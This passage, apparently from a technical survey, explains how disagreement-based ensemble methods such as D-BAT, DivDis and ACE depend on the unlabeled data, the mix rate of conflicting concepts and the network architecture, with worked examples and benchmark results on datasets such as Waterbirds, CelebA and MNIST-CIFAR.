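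Simplicity favours the shape model, which uses one feature while its rival combines two. But if the unlabeled set also contains matched inputs with the marker, the disagreement loss favours the rival, because the rival disagrees with model 1 on all the unlabeled inputs and the shape model disagrees with it only on the mismatched ones.

The unlabeled images need not show the same kinds of object as the source data. Pagliardini and colleagues illustrate this with a model that recognises the African crowned crane by a simple feature that porcupines share. If a second model has to disagree with the first about an unlabeled picture of a porcupine, it can't use that feature and may use the crane's beak and red throat pouch instead. The porcupine is useful because it has the shared feature but not the beak or pouch. A picture with none of the crane's features wouldn't help the second model in this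 way.

### Unlabeled data from elsewhere

Pagliardini and colleagues tested how much the choice of unlabeled images matters by training D-BAT twice on each of several data sets, once with unlabeled images from the test distribution and once with unlabeled images from elsewhere. The table gives the test accuracy of whichever of two models did better on labeled validation data. MNIST-Fashion is built like MNIST-CIFAR, but with a coat or a dress in place of the vehicle.

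| Data set | Substitute unlabeled images | Standard training | D-BAT, test distribution | D-BAT, substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-CIFAR | The same digits, with pictures of anything but cars and trucks | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| MNIST-Fashion | The same digits, with any clothing but coats and dresses | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Camelyon17 (tumor images) | Images from a different hospital | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |
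| Colored-MNIST | Digits 5 to 9 in random colors | 12.3%, then 27.1% | 90.2% | 90.1% |

D-BAT beat standard training in every row, even with substitute images, but on MNIST-CIFAR the substitutes cut its advantage from 23 percentage points to 8. They keep the digits 0 and 1, which the first model relies on, but show other things, such as frogs and cats, below them. Because the digit and the picture are unrelated, a head that uses only the picture can disagree with the first model on about half of these images, whereas one that predicts the opposite of what the digit indicates whenever there is no vehicle can disagree on all of them. It can't use this cue when the unlabeled images show cars and trucks. The test images all show vehicles, so on them that head would follow the digit and score 50%. With the substitutes, D-BAT scored 58.0%, which is not far above this, although a head that had simply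 learned the vehicles badly could score the same.

The loss on MNIST-Fashion was smaller, probably because other clothes vary in some of the ways that distinguish coats from dresses. Pullovers and trousers differ in sleeves and length, for example, while little about a frog helps to separate cars from trucks. On Camelyon17, the substitutes are tissue images for the same diagnostic task, so the relevant feature should still vary. Some of the loss there may come from the second model never having seen images from the test hospital.

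The Colored-MNIST result does not prove that substitution can be harmless, because the two runs were different tasks. To make digits 5 to 9 unfamiliar, the experimenters removed them from the training and test data, which left five classes instead of ten. This easier task raised the accuracy of standard training from 12.3% to 27.1%, so it may also have hidden a drop in D-BAT's accuracy caused by the substitution.

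Another experiment used Office-Home, a collection of images of 65 kinds of everyday object. The models were trained on product photographs and clip art, then tested on ordinary photographs. Using artworks instead of ordinary photographs as the unlabeled images made no clear difference, but even with the photographs, D-BAT had gained less than a point over standard training.

All these figures measure accuracy, and substitution could harm flagging more than it harms accuracy. On MNIST-CIFAR, suppose the first model predicts from the digit, and the second does the same but gives the opposite answer whenever the image contains no vehicle. Their disagreements would flag every image of a frog but no image in which a car or truck is paired with a mismatched digit.

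### Early stopping on a mixed unlabeled set

In novelty detection, the goal is disagreement on everything unfamiliar. Pagliardini and colleagues trained D-BAT to distinguish 0s from 1s, with the digits 2 to 9 as unlabeled data, and tested it on artificial blends and extrapolations of a 0 and a 1. Its uncertainty was high even far from the boundary between the classes, where ordinary ensembles remained confident. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* uses blurred versions of about 30% of the training images, so the heads learn to disagree about inputs whose labels were never in doubt.

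Real unlabeled sets usually mix familiar inputs with new ones, and a novelty detector should not flag the familiar ones. Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang (2020), in *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement*, avoid flagging them by stopping training early. They make several copies of a network already trained on the source data. They then train each copy on the source data plus the entire unlabeled set, with a single arbitrary label for all the unlabeled inputs.

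In the cow and camel example, one copy would train with "cow" for every unlabeled photograph and another with "camel". Suppose the unlabeled set contains both zebras and ordinary cows on grass. Nothing in the source data contradicts either label for a zebra, so both copies learn it quickly. The label "camel" for a cow on grass contradicts many source photographs, so the second copy learns it late. If training stops in between, the copies agree on the cow and disagree on the zebra. The program chooses when to stop by monitoring accuracy on held-out source data, which starts to fall once the copies learn the wrong labels.

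Țifrea and colleagues prove that such a moment exists for a two-layer network if the data form well-separated clusters of similar size and few of the labels in each cluster are wrong. In practice, the method also worked when novel inputs were much less common than familiar ones. With five CIFAR-10 classes as source data and an unlabeled set split evenly between those and the other five, it reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.89, against 0.80 for an ordinary ensemble. At a threshold that catches 95% of the novel images, it still flagged 43% of the familiar ones, compared with 61% for the ordinary ensemble. On a medical benchmark, its average area was 0.91, against 0.85 for the best earlier method.

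Early stopping therefore reduces false alarms on familiar inputs, but it does not distinguish unfamiliar inputs with clear labels from ambiguous ones. Țifrea and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR10v2, a second collection with the same ten classes that its creators had built to match the first as closely as possible. The creators had trained a classifier to tell the two apart and got 52.9% accuracy, close to guessing, but Țifrea and colleagues got 67% with their own. Their ensembles separated the collections with an area of 0.76, or 0.91 when they trained the networks from scratch, measured on the same unlabeled images used in training. This suggests that cues to an image's origin remain even when people try hard to remove them. The separation is a success for novelty detection, but it would produce many false alarms in ambiguity detection, and Țifrea and colleagues warn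 that a classifier may still be right about many shifted inputs.

Early stopping may even produce more disagreement on the wrong inputs. When the novel classes resembled the source data, the copies took longer to learn the arbitrary labels, and training stopped before they had learned all of them. A cow on sand consists entirely of familiar parts, so it may produce less disagreement than a zebra or a badly corrupted image. Țifrea and colleagues did not test conflicting combinations like this.

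### Removing the cue

*Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (Rubinstein and Scimeca, 2024) does without a separate unlabeled set by having the ensemble members disagree on hard training images, which made the approach practical on ImageNet. No member can then gain by recognising where an image came from. But if the spurious correlation is complete, even the hard training images include no cow on sand. Pagliardini and colleagues tried altering training examples slightly until the models disagreed. This worked for points in a plane but not for images, because some tiny, meaningless change to an image nearly always makes deep networks disagree.

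An engineer could also filter the unlabeled set by training a classifier to tell source images from unlabeled ones, then discarding the images it most confidently classifies as unlabeled. Like the distance penalty that Daniels and colleagues suggest, this can go too far, because a good enough classifier would also discard cows on sand. A weaker one might do better. If animals and backgrounds are evenly mixed in the unlabeled set, half of the photographs show cows and half show grass, just as in the source data. A linear classifier that receives the animal, the background and the tint as separate inputs could then use only the tint to tell the two sets apart, so it would discard tinted photographs and keep untinted cows on sand. However, real networks rarely separate features this cleanly, and if every unlabeled photograph has the tint, the filter leaves no unlabeled photographs to train on.

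Daniels and colleagues mention the same difficulty in another setting. They suggest that novelty detectors might help estimate the mix rate, but add that the detectors would have to ignore inputs that come from a new domain but on which the concepts still agree.

Research on estimating a classifier's error without labels provides some of the closest tests of such remedies. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the first on source data and disagree with it on new data. The more the critic disagrees on the new data, the higher the estimated upper limit on the first classifier's error. The critic's objective is almost the same as D-BAT's, so a critic that can tell the new data from the source data can exaggerate the disagreement. Rosenfeld and Garg reduce that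 risk by restricting the critic to linear functions of features the first classifier has already learned.

In *ODD*, Mishra and Liu (2025) repeated these tests on a wide range of image collections and one collection of online comments. When the critics took the network's features as input, the predicted accuracy was off by 28.4 percentage points on average. It was nearly always too low, because the critics disagreed with the first classifier far more than its real errors justified. When the critics could use only the network's final class scores, the average error fell to 15.3 points, and the estimates were still valid (no higher than the true accuracy) in 98.9% of cases. Restricting the critics' inputs therefore removed a lot of unjustified disagreement, but it would make an ambiguity detector less effective if it also removed the intended concept.

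Mishra and Liu's own method weights each new input by a separate classifier's estimate of the probability that it comes from the new data. Inputs that look like source data then get little weight, so the critic no longer has to agree and disagree on the same kind of input. This cut the average error further, to 11.9 points, with 93.4% of the estimates valid. The weighting addresses D-BAT's difficulty with familiar, clear inputs, but it doesn't protect against the shortcut, because it gives the most weight to disagreement on the inputs that are easiest to tell from the source data.

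The study also provides evidence about penalising the distance between data sets, which Daniels and colleagues propose but do not test. Some of its networks had received adversarial training, which pushes a network towards features that do not show which data set an input came from. For those networks, Rosenfeld and Garg's method was off by only 8.8 points, but just 75.0% of its estimates were valid. With Mishra and Liu's weighting, the figures were 7.4 points and 73.3%. Mishra and Liu attribute this to the networks sometimes losing important information about the new data, which makes the two data sets look more alike than they are, so the critic disagrees too little. The comparison is between networks trained in different ways and concerns error estimates rather than flags, but it fits the earlier worry that too strong a penalty would hide real conflicts along with irrelevant differences.

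## Changing how often the concepts conflict in the unlabeled set

An unlabeled set with no tint, timestamp or stray files can still mislead a detector, because each method's training loss is lowest at a particular rate of disagreement. D-BAT's loss is lowest when the two heads disagree on every input, DivDis's when they disagree on half of the inputs (if the labels are balanced), and ACE's when they disagree on at least a chosen share. If the real concepts conflict at some other rate, two heads that follow them exactly have a higher loss than two heads that follow nothing of interest.

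### A hundred photographs

Suppose the unlabeled set has 45 cows on grass, 45 camels on sand, 5 cows on sand and 5 camels on grass. Half of the photographs show cows and half show grass, and the mix rate is 0.1. A perfect detector would flag the ten photographs of cows on sand and camels on grass.

If one head follows the animal and the other the background, the four combinations of answers have counts of 45, 5, 5 and 45. Their mutual information, in nats (the unit for natural logarithms), is

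$$0.9\log\frac{0.45}{0.25}+0.1\log\frac{0.05}{0.25}\approx 0.37$$

A pair of heads that assigns 25 photographs to each combination of labels scores zero, so DivDis training favors it. That pair disagrees on 50 photographs. Only ten photographs are conflicting, so at least 40 of the disagreements fall on ordinary cows on grass and camels on sand.

The source labels should prevent this if mutual information isn't weighted too heavily, because ordinary photographs look just like the source data. Lee and colleagues gave mutual information a weight of 10 on most of their data sets, so the true pair would have a penalty of 3.7. Suppose instead that one head gives each label a probability of 50% on every photograph, labeled or not. Its classification loss rises to log 2, about 0.69, but the mutual information falls to zero and the label shares stay balanced. The total loss is then 0.69 instead of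 3.7. At any weight above about 1.9, this guessing head gives a lower total loss than a head that follows a real concept.

For D-BAT, suppose the first model follows the background with full confidence and the second cannot tell source photographs from unlabeled ones. Let $p$ be the probability that the second model gives to the correct label on ordinary photographs. Fitting the source labels costs $-\log p$, while agreeing with the first model costs $-\log(1-p)$ on 90% of the unlabeled set. The best $p$ minimises

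$$-\log p-0.9\,\alpha\log(1-p),\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad p=\frac{1}{1+0.9\,\alpha}$$

When α is 0.01, $p$ is 0.99 and the damage is slight. When α is 1, $p$ is 0.53, barely better than a guess, and above about 1.1 the second model gets ordinary photographs wrong. Pagliardini and colleagues likewise found that smaller weights worked better when the unlabeled data were close to the training data, and they warn that too large a weight can force the second model to make errors. But a small weight also weakens the push towards the animal on the ten photographs that matter.

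When ACE treats the set as one batch and uses a bound of 0.1, it selects five photographs for each pattern of disagreement. The true pair disagrees on exactly five photographs in each pattern, so its loss is close to zero. With a bound of 0.5, ACE selects 25 for each pattern. The true pair still disagrees on only five in each, so the other 40 selected photographs are ordinary ones, where the pseudo-label is wrong for one of the heads. If both heads are 99% confident, the loss of the true pair rises from 0.04 to 7.4.

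The table shows what each method's unlabeled loss favours when the source labels do not hold it back.

| Method | Disagreements at the lowest loss | Fewest possible false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| DivDis, balanced answers | 50 | 40 |
| D-BAT | 100 | 90 |
| ACE, bound 0.1 | 10 or more | 0 |
| ACE, bound 0.5 | 50 or more | 40 |

### The rotating boundary

Benoit and colleagues derived the exact effect of the mix rate for the two-dimensional grid. Their Proposition 1 assumes that every classifier's boundary is a straight line through the centre of the square and that the first classifier has learned the up–down rule. The unlabeled set always covers the two conflicting quadrants, and they lower the mix rate from 1 to 0.5 by adding more of the two source quadrants. To compare the losses on equal terms, they trained DivDis heads one after another, as in D-BAT, and called this version DivDis-Seq.

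At a mix rate of 1, D-BAT finds the left–right rule, which is the intended concept, and DivDis-Seq finds the diagonal. At 0.5, DivDis-Seq finds the left–right rule and D-BAT finds the reverse of the up–down rule. In between, the DivDis-Seq boundary rotates. Written in terms of the mix rate $r$, its angle from the horizontal is

$$\beta=90^\circ-\arctan\frac{2r-1}{r}$$

The formula follows from the areas. The second head must disagree with the first on half of the unlabeled set, and a boundary that fits the source labels can disagree with the up–down rule only inside the conflicting quadrants. When those quadrants hold the entire unlabeled set, the boundary must cut each of them in half. When they hold only half of it, the heads must disagree everywhere in both quadrants, so the boundary is vertical.

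The same areas imply that DivDis-Seq, used as a detector, would raise no false alarms in this range but would flag only $1/(2r)$ of the conflicting inputs.

| Mix rate | Angle of the DivDis-Seq boundary | Conflicting inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45° | 50% |
| 0.75 | 56° | 67% |
| 0.5 | 90° | 100% |

The proposition does not cover mix rates below 0.5, but the argument about areas still applies there. At a mix rate of 0.1, a boundary independent of the up–down rule would have to disagree with it on 40 of every 90 unlabeled points in the source quadrants. It would then misclassify 44% of the source data, so DivDis would have the same conflict between fitting the source data and disagreeing on the unlabeled data that D-BAT has at any rate below 1.

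In theory, D-BAT's boundary jumps suddenly instead of rotating. If predictions are fully confident, a single unlabeled point on which the two models agree makes the loss infinite, so the second model reverses as soon as the unlabeled set includes any of the source quadrants. Real classifiers are less confident, and in Benoit and colleagues' experiments the D-BAT boundary turned gradually. They got the same pattern with small neural networks, whose boundaries can curve. D-BAT found the left–right rule only at a mix rate of 1, and at 0.75 and 0.5 it misclassified training data. They did not prove a result for the original DivDis, whose heads train together, but in experiments DivDis found both rules at 0.5 and missed the intended one at 1.

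These results also settle an argument between the two founding papers, each of which was right about its own unlabeled set. Pagliardini and colleagues called mutual information "theoretically the wrong measure to use" because, on the grid, it picks the diagonal where plain disagreement picks the correct rule. Their unlabeled points were only in the conflicting quadrants (a mix rate of 1). Lee and colleagues used all four quadrants, where mutual information picks the correct rule and plain disagreement does not.

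### Accuracy on images

Benoit and colleagues repeated the test on MNIST-CIFAR, varying how often 0s appear with trucks and 1s with cars in the unlabeled set. They trained small convolutional networks and measured accuracy on held-out images, half of which had conflicting concepts, using whichever hypothesis recognised the vehicle best. D-BAT did best when the concepts always conflicted in the unlabeled set, and both versions of DivDis did best when they conflicted half the time. At other rates, a method's accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points. MNIST-Fashion gave a similar pattern.

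The experimenters had set the disagreement weights high, at 5 for D-BAT and 50 for DivDis, to see what each loss does when it is fully optimized. By the same reasoning as for the hundred photographs, a weight of 5 at a mix rate of 0.5 would make D-BAT's second model assign the correct label a probability of only 0.29 on ordinary images. They also chose the best weight separately for each mix rate, using labeled validation images, but the pattern hardly changed. Larger weights generally gave higher accuracy, and training more hypotheses did not recover the lost accuracy either.

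The effect was far smaller on CelebA-CC, a set of celebrity photographs in which hair colour is the intended concept and gender always matches it in the source data.

| Mix rate | D-BAT | DivDis-Seq |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.6% | 84.8% |
| 0.5 | 82.8% | 86.1% |
| 0 | 74.6% | 73.2% |

Each method again does best at the mix rate the theory predicts, but moving between rates of 1 and 0.5 changes each method's result by less than two points. At a rate of 1, the two methods are practically tied. The 30-point losses come from composite images with two cleanly separate parts. These figures also cover only the better hypothesis.

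### When the concepts never conflict

At a mix rate of zero, every unlabeled photograph shows a cow on grass or a camel on sand, so the animal rule and the background rule give the same answer on every labeled and unlabeled input. All three losses depend only on the heads' answers, so replacing one rule with the other leaves every loss unchanged, regardless of the number of heads or the weights. Accordingly, accuracy on MNIST-CIFAR approached chance as the mix rate approached zero.

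A detector trained on such a set could still flag inputs as ambiguous. The true pair has mutual information of log 2, the highest possible for balanced labels, and it agrees on every unlabeled input, which is the worst case for D-BAT. ACE would also penalise the pair if its bound were large enough to select any input. All three methods therefore still push the heads to differ, and on the unlabeled set they can differ only on clear inputs.

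A small unlabeled set can reach this limit by chance. If the concepts conflict on 1% of the photographs in deployment, a random sample of 100 has about a 37% chance of containing no conflict.

### When the true concepts get the best score

Daniels and colleagues generalised these results in 2025 by borrowing the term "proper" from forecasting, where a scoring rule is proper if the true answer always gets the best possible score. Here, a loss is proper if no pair of heads can get a lower value on the unlabeled set than the true pair of concepts.

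They proved that D-BAT's loss is proper only at a mix rate of 1, since any agreement costs something. ACE's is proper as long as the bound for each pattern of disagreement does not exceed the pattern's true share. In that case the inputs that the true pair ranks highest really do have the pattern, and the loss is zero. The DivDis loss is proper only if the concepts are independent. If $a$ and $b$ are the shares of the unlabeled set to which the two concepts give label 0, this happens at a mix rate of

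$$r^*=a(1-b)+(1-a)b$$

The ACE proof treats the unlabeled set as a whole, but training uses batches. In the image experiments, each batch had 64 unlabeled inputs, so a bound of 0.1 selects three for each pattern. If the true mix rate is also 0.1 and the two patterns are equally common, more than a third of random batches contain fewer than three inputs with a given pattern. A bound equal to the true rate is therefore too high for many batches, so a slightly lower one would be safer.

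Daniels and colleagues describe a proper score as necessary but not sufficient. Ordinary training with no disagreement term shows why. The true pair fits all the labels and gets the best score, but so do two identical heads that both follow the background. ACE with a low bound has a milder form of the same defect, since its heads can reach zero loss while missing most of the conflicts. D-BAT and DivDis have the problem even at the right mix rate. At a rate of 1, any confident model and its reverse satisfy D-BAT's disagreement term, and at 0.5 the timestamp pair described earlier satisfies DivDis. A strictly proper score, which only the true pair could minimise, would exclude all of these, but none of the three losses is strictly proper.

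Daniels and colleagues also qualify the word "necessary", which applies only to a search that always finds the lowest loss. The proofs also leave out the source labels, which can outweigh a small penalty on the true pair. With a penalty weight of 0.0001, Pagliardini and colleagues raised accuracy on the original Waterbirds from 86.0% to 88.7%, even though bird and background conflict on about half of the images in their unlabeled set, far from D-BAT's ideal.

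Training also cannot optimise the number of disagreements directly, because a count does not change smoothly as the network changes, so researchers minimise a smooth substitute. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) shows that some substitutes are inconsistent, meaning that the classifier with the lowest substitute loss need not be the one that disagrees most. One of these is used in a 2023 statistical test for changes in data. The paper places D-BAT in the same family of methods, but a flaw in one substitute does not necessarily apply to another.

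### Unbalanced classes

The formula for $r^*$ gives 0.5 whenever at least one of the concepts divides the unlabeled set evenly. If neither does, the best mix rate for DivDis is no longer 0.5. Suppose 90% of the photographs show cows and 90% show grass. Independent concepts would then conflict on 18% of the photographs, and no two concepts with these proportions could conflict on more than 20%. The best mix rate for DivDis here is 0.18, which would be far too low with balanced classes.

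The same happens in real data sets. When Daniels and colleagues changed the mix rate of CelebA-CC, the shares of the labels changed too. At a mix rate of 0.5, independence would have required a rate of 0.59. The actual and required rates were equal at 0.75, so the DivDis loss is proper on this data set at that rate. On Waterbirds-CC and their version of MultiNLI, the two rates were equal at 0.5.

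The label-share term in DivDis can add to the mismatch because it normally uses one expected share for both heads. In Waterbirds-CC, one kind of bird makes up 79% of the unlabeled images, but the two backgrounds are equally common. If the expected share is 79%, the term gives a penalty of about 0.2, before weighting, to a head that classifies every background correctly. This seems to do little harm in practice. Lee and colleagues tried a range of expected shares on Waterbirds, and even a poor choice of 10% left worst-group accuracy near 80%.

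ACE depends on the balance between the two patterns of disagreement. In CelebA-CC at a mix rate of 0.5, one pattern covers 49% of the unlabeled images and the other only 1%. A total bound of 0.5 matches their combined share, but splitting it evenly requires 25% of each, so nearly all the selections for the rarer pattern are wrong. This is why Daniels and colleagues pooled the patterns on their three unbalanced data sets. Performance fell when they instead pooled the patterns on balanced data and separated them on unbalanced data. An engineer therefore needs to know something about the balance of the conflicts as well as their total number.

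### Six data sets at five mix rates

In the broadest test, from the same 2025 paper, Daniels and colleagues compared D-BAT, DivDis and ACE with bounds of 0.1 and 0.5 on the clustered grid, MNIST-CIFAR, a similar set with clothing, Waterbirds-CC, CelebA-CC and MultiNLI. They set the mix rate to 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and ran each configuration three times. They measured accuracy on both concepts and compared it with standard training, using test labels to match heads to concepts.

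Averaged over the data sets, DivDis did best at a mix rate of 0.5 and D-BAT at 1, and each did worse as the rate moved away from its best value. ACE with a bound of 0.1 beat every other method at a mix rate of 0.1. With a bound of 0.5, ACE beat every other method at rates of 0.5 and above, including the rates where DivDis and D-BAT did best, but it did poorly at lower rates because the bound was too high.

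With the lower bound, ACE became less accurate as the mix rate rose, even though its loss stays proper throughout that range. This is direct evidence that a proper loss isn't enough. As conflicts become more common, a bound of 0.1 covers a smaller fraction of them, and the heads can meet it without fully learning the concepts, so the bound has no safe default.

Raising the bound gradually during training reduces the harm from setting it too high. This substantially improved ACE with a bound of 0.5 at low mix rates, probably because the early selections contain mostly real conflicts and the heads learn those first. It made only a modest difference with a bound of 0.1.

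D-BAT's median was low at every mix rate, so the mix rate does not explain all of its results. Daniels and colleagues suggest that the method does poorly when neither concept is much simpler than the other. The first model then learns a blend of the two, like the diagonal on the grid, and a second model trained to disagree with that blend learns neither concept. In support of this explanation, average accuracy on the bird in the original Waterbirds rose from 60.2% to 89.6% when they gave D-BAT's first model background labels. Tuning may also have affected the results, since they set the weight of each disagreement term at the data sets' default mix rates, mostly near 0.5, though they report that the best settings changed little at other rates in early trials.

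### Estimating the mix rate

Outside an experiment, nobody knows the mix rate in advance. This problem seldom shows up in published results because researchers balanced many of the benchmark sets by hand. Benoit and colleagues suggest combining several losses according to an estimate of the rate, or collecting unlabeled data with a chosen rate, but both require a way to measure the rate.

Daniels and colleagues propose estimating the rate from ACE's validation loss on held-out source and unlabeled data. An engineer trains ACE repeatedly with different bounds and picks the highest bound before the loss rises. Because the loss is an average over the selected inputs, it should stay about level until the bound exceeds the true rate, then rise. With the hundred photographs and 99% confident heads, the true pair's loss is 0.04 at a bound of 0.1, 1.6 at 0.12 and 4.6 at 0.2.

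The prediction of such a sharp rise assumes that the heads stay fixed, but they are retrained for each bound. Heads that find another reliable way to disagree can keep the loss low beyond the true rate. Validation on held-out photographs would catch heads that had memorised arbitrary answers, but not heads that used a timestamp, since held-out photographs have timestamps too. The method estimates how much the heads can disagree while the loss stays low, which equals the mix rate only if the concepts are the easiest thing for them to disagree about.

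The validation loss gave a very strong signal on the two synthetic image data sets and a moderately strong one on Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC. Using this signal to make a decision requires a threshold for how much the loss may rise. Daniels and colleagues picked the highest bound whose loss fell within the 20th percentile of their estimates, and they acknowledge choosing this figure ad hoc, knowing the true mix rate and the test results. They also note that the procedure takes many training runs and that the threshold still needs testing on other data and models. The experiment therefore shows that the validation loss contains information about the mix rate, but not that an engineer who doesn't know the mix rate could estimate it from the loss.

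The engineer could estimate the mix rate more directly by labeling a random sample of 100 unlabeled photographs. If a standard classifier follows the background, its error rate on that sample estimates the mix rate, with a standard error of about three percentage points when the true rate is 10%. But the engineer would then already have about ten labeled photographs on which the concepts conflict, and the detector is meant to find such photographs.

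## Changing the network so that the intended concept is never found

Even with an ideal unlabeled set, disagreement training can only find functions in the hypothesis class. If the intended concept lies outside that class, every head learns some other function. The architecture may be unable to express the concept, a feature extractor may have discarded it, or training may keep finding other functions that fit the labels equally well.

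Some architectures cannot represent the intended concept. On the grid, for example, no straight boundary can separate the lower right quadrant from the other three, so linear heads would miss an intended concept of that shape. Large neural networks seldom have this problem because they can represent practically any labeling.

A feature extractor consists of the layers that turn an input into the numbers a head receives. Suppose the extractor keeps only the height of each point on the grid. The source data cover every height, so the up–down rule is the only one that fits the labels, and no head can follow the left–right rule. More generally, if an extractor $\phi$ gives two inputs the same features, $\phi(x)=\phi(x')$, every head must give them the same answer. Pagliardini and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier method that trains diverse heads on a fixed encoder, because a feature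 the encoder has discarded is "effectively lost". D-BAT's worst-case argument also fails in this example, because it assumes that the intended concept is in the class. All the heads that fit the labels agree, so the supposed upper limit on the error is zero, yet the up–down rule is wrong on half of the square.

Training can also miss a concept that the features contain. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) shows this for linear heads on pretrained features. Among the boundaries that separate the classes, training tends towards the one with the smallest weights, and a feature that varies widely needs only a small weight. Suppose the animal feature is always +1 or −1, the background feature is always +5 or −5, and their signs always match in the source data. The smallest weights that give every photograph a score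 of at least 1 in the right direction are 1/26 for the animal and 5/26 for the background. The background then supplies 25/26 of the score and determines the prediction for every photograph in which the two features conflict, although a head that used only the animal would fit the source labels just as well.

### Why choosing a head comes too late

The second stage of DivDis uses a person's labels to select one of the heads trained in the first stage. These labels don't change the heads, so the result cannot be better than the best head.

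Daniels and colleagues allow the intended classifier to be a combination of several heads. That helps only if the heads together carry the necessary information. If one head classifies by background and the other by brightness, a cow and a camel on equally bright sand get the same pair of answers, and no rule based on those answers can tell them apart.

Benoit and colleagues therefore studied the first stage separately. They assumed a perfect choice among the heads and varied the network.

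### Ten networks on two data sets

They ran D-BAT and DivDis with ten networks. Two were trained from scratch, a ResNet50 (a convolutional network) and a vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The other eight were pretrained on ImageNet in various ways. The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-CC and average accuracy on Office-Home, in percent, for six of the ten. MoCo-v2, MAE and DINO are ways of pretraining without labels.

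| Network and pretraining | Waterbirds-CC: standard | D-BAT | DivDis | Office-Home: standard | D-BAT | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, none | 8.6 | 15.0 | 25.0 | 10.4 | 9.5 | 7.0 |
| ResNet50, with labels | 30.1 | 67.7 | 70.5 | 58.3 | 58.2 | 55.9 |
| ResNet50, MoCo-v2 | 35.6 | 36.1 | 49.4 | 25.2 | 27.1 | 28.3 |
| ViT, with labels | 33.1 | 57.2 | 22.7 | 75.9 | 79.2 | 70.7 |
| ViT, MAE | 11.9 | 55.5 | 38.9 | 61.2 | 61.9 | 47.9 |
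| ViT, DINO | 9.2 | 47.6 | 11.2 | 55.5 | 61.6 | 10.3 |

The gap between the best and second-best network ranged from about 10 to 21 percentage points, depending on the method and data set. With both methods, the ResNet50 pretrained with labels did best on Waterbirds-CC and the ViT pretrained with labels did best on Office-Home. ImageNet accuracy predicted these results poorly. The MAE network had the highest ImageNet accuracy after fine-tuning but trailed the best network by 12 to 32 points on these data sets. Training more heads on the second-best network did not close the gap.

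On Office-Home, the two best networks for D-BAT already differed by almost 15 points with standard training, so most of their gap under D-BAT reflects how well each network recognises objects in an unfamiliar style rather than the effect of disagreement. Waterbirds-CC is more informative about disagreement. MoCo-v2 did best there with standard training but gained only half a point from D-BAT, while MAE rose from 11.9% to 55.5%. An engineer could not have predicted from the standard training results which networks would benefit from D-BAT.

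The networks in the first two rows have the same architecture and can express the same functions, so the gain of more than 45 points on Waterbirds-CC must come from which of those functions training can reach. The DINO network scored 55.5% on Office-Home with standard training but 10.3% with DivDis, so useful features were available at the start and DivDis failed to use or preserve them. Some of these failures may be due to tuning. Benoit and colleagues used one learning rate throughout and tuned mainly the disagreement weight, plus the training length for D-BAT. They also turned off DivDis's usual random alteration of the training images and replaced its rebuilt version of Waterbirds with the one D-BAT had used, so their DivDis figures are not directly comparable with the original ones.

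On the original Waterbirds, pretraining raised worst-group accuracy to 59.1% for D-BAT and 81.3% for DivDis, more than twice what the same network had reached from scratch with each method. The heads' agreement scores, which measure how natural their answers are for a network, fell slightly, to 0.86 for both methods, so they did not reflect the improvement.

### One training set, two unlabeled sets

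Benoit and colleagues also designed an experiment in which the better of two networks depends on the unlabeled data. It compares ResNet18, a small convolutional network, with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simpler network with no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours. The intended concept separates CIFAR-10's airplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer from its dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. The researchers built the experiment in five steps.

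1. From the machine-found labelings of Andrei Atanov and colleagues, they took one that suits MLPs and one that suits ResNet18s. Each type of network had a higher agreement score on its own labeling than on the other's, and both labelings scored higher than the intended concept.
2. They selected about 12,000 training images on which the intended concept and both spurious labelings agree.
3. They trained each network on these images in the standard way, then replaced its spurious labeling on all other images with its own predictions. This tied each labeling more closely to what its network really learns.
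4. They selected two unlabeled sets of about 24,000 images. In one, the intended label is always the opposite of the MLP's rule and matches ResNet18's rule half the time. In the other, the two networks swap roles.
5. They ran D-BAT with two models of the same type and tested it on held-out images selected in the same way as the unlabeled set.

The first unlabeled set contains four kinds of image in equal numbers:

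| Intended label | MLP's rule | ResNet18's rule | Reverse of MLP's rule | Reverse of ResNet18's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

D-BAT's first model learns its network's own rule, and the second model must contradict it. For the MLP, contradicting the first model on every image gives exactly the intended labels. For ResNet18 it gives the intended label on only half of the images. On the other unlabeled set the positions are reversed, and so were the results:

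| Unlabeled set | MLP | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| Intended label always contradicts the MLP's rule | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| Intended label always contradicts ResNet18's rule | 55.4% | 77.0% |

All four runs used the same training images, but the mix rate between the intended concept and the rule the network learns first was 1 in the successful runs and 0.5 in the others. The relevant mix rate therefore depends on the network as well as the data, so an engineer cannot match a disagreement loss to an unlabeled set without knowing which shortcut the network will take.

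When the experimenters gradually changed one unlabeled set into the other, the advantage shifted steadily from the MLP to ResNet18. Replacing the MLP with a ViT produced the same reversal, but a smaller one. The ViT scored 76.4% to ResNet18's 58.1% on the set that suited the ViT, and 68.1% to ResNet18's 79.0% on the other.

These accuracies don't prove that the successful networks learned to recognise the ten classes. In those runs, the right answer on the test images is also always the opposite of the first model's rule, so a second model that consistently contradicts the first would score well even without recognising the classes. The experimenters also knew both shortcuts when they chose the images, much as an attacker would. The experiment shows how much the choice of network can matter, but not how often such reversals occur in ordinary data. It covers only D-BAT, because DivDis trains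 its heads together and has no fixed first model to build the data around.

### A choice between two wrong rules

A detector can flag many inputs even when no head follows the intended concept. Suppose the intended concept is the animal in a photograph, and every grass photograph in the source data is dark while every sand photograph is bright. If one head follows the background and the other follows brightness, they disagree about dark sand and bright grass, whichever animal is present. A person who examines these photographs to find out what the heads disagree about would have to choose between background and brightness, neither of which is the intended concept.

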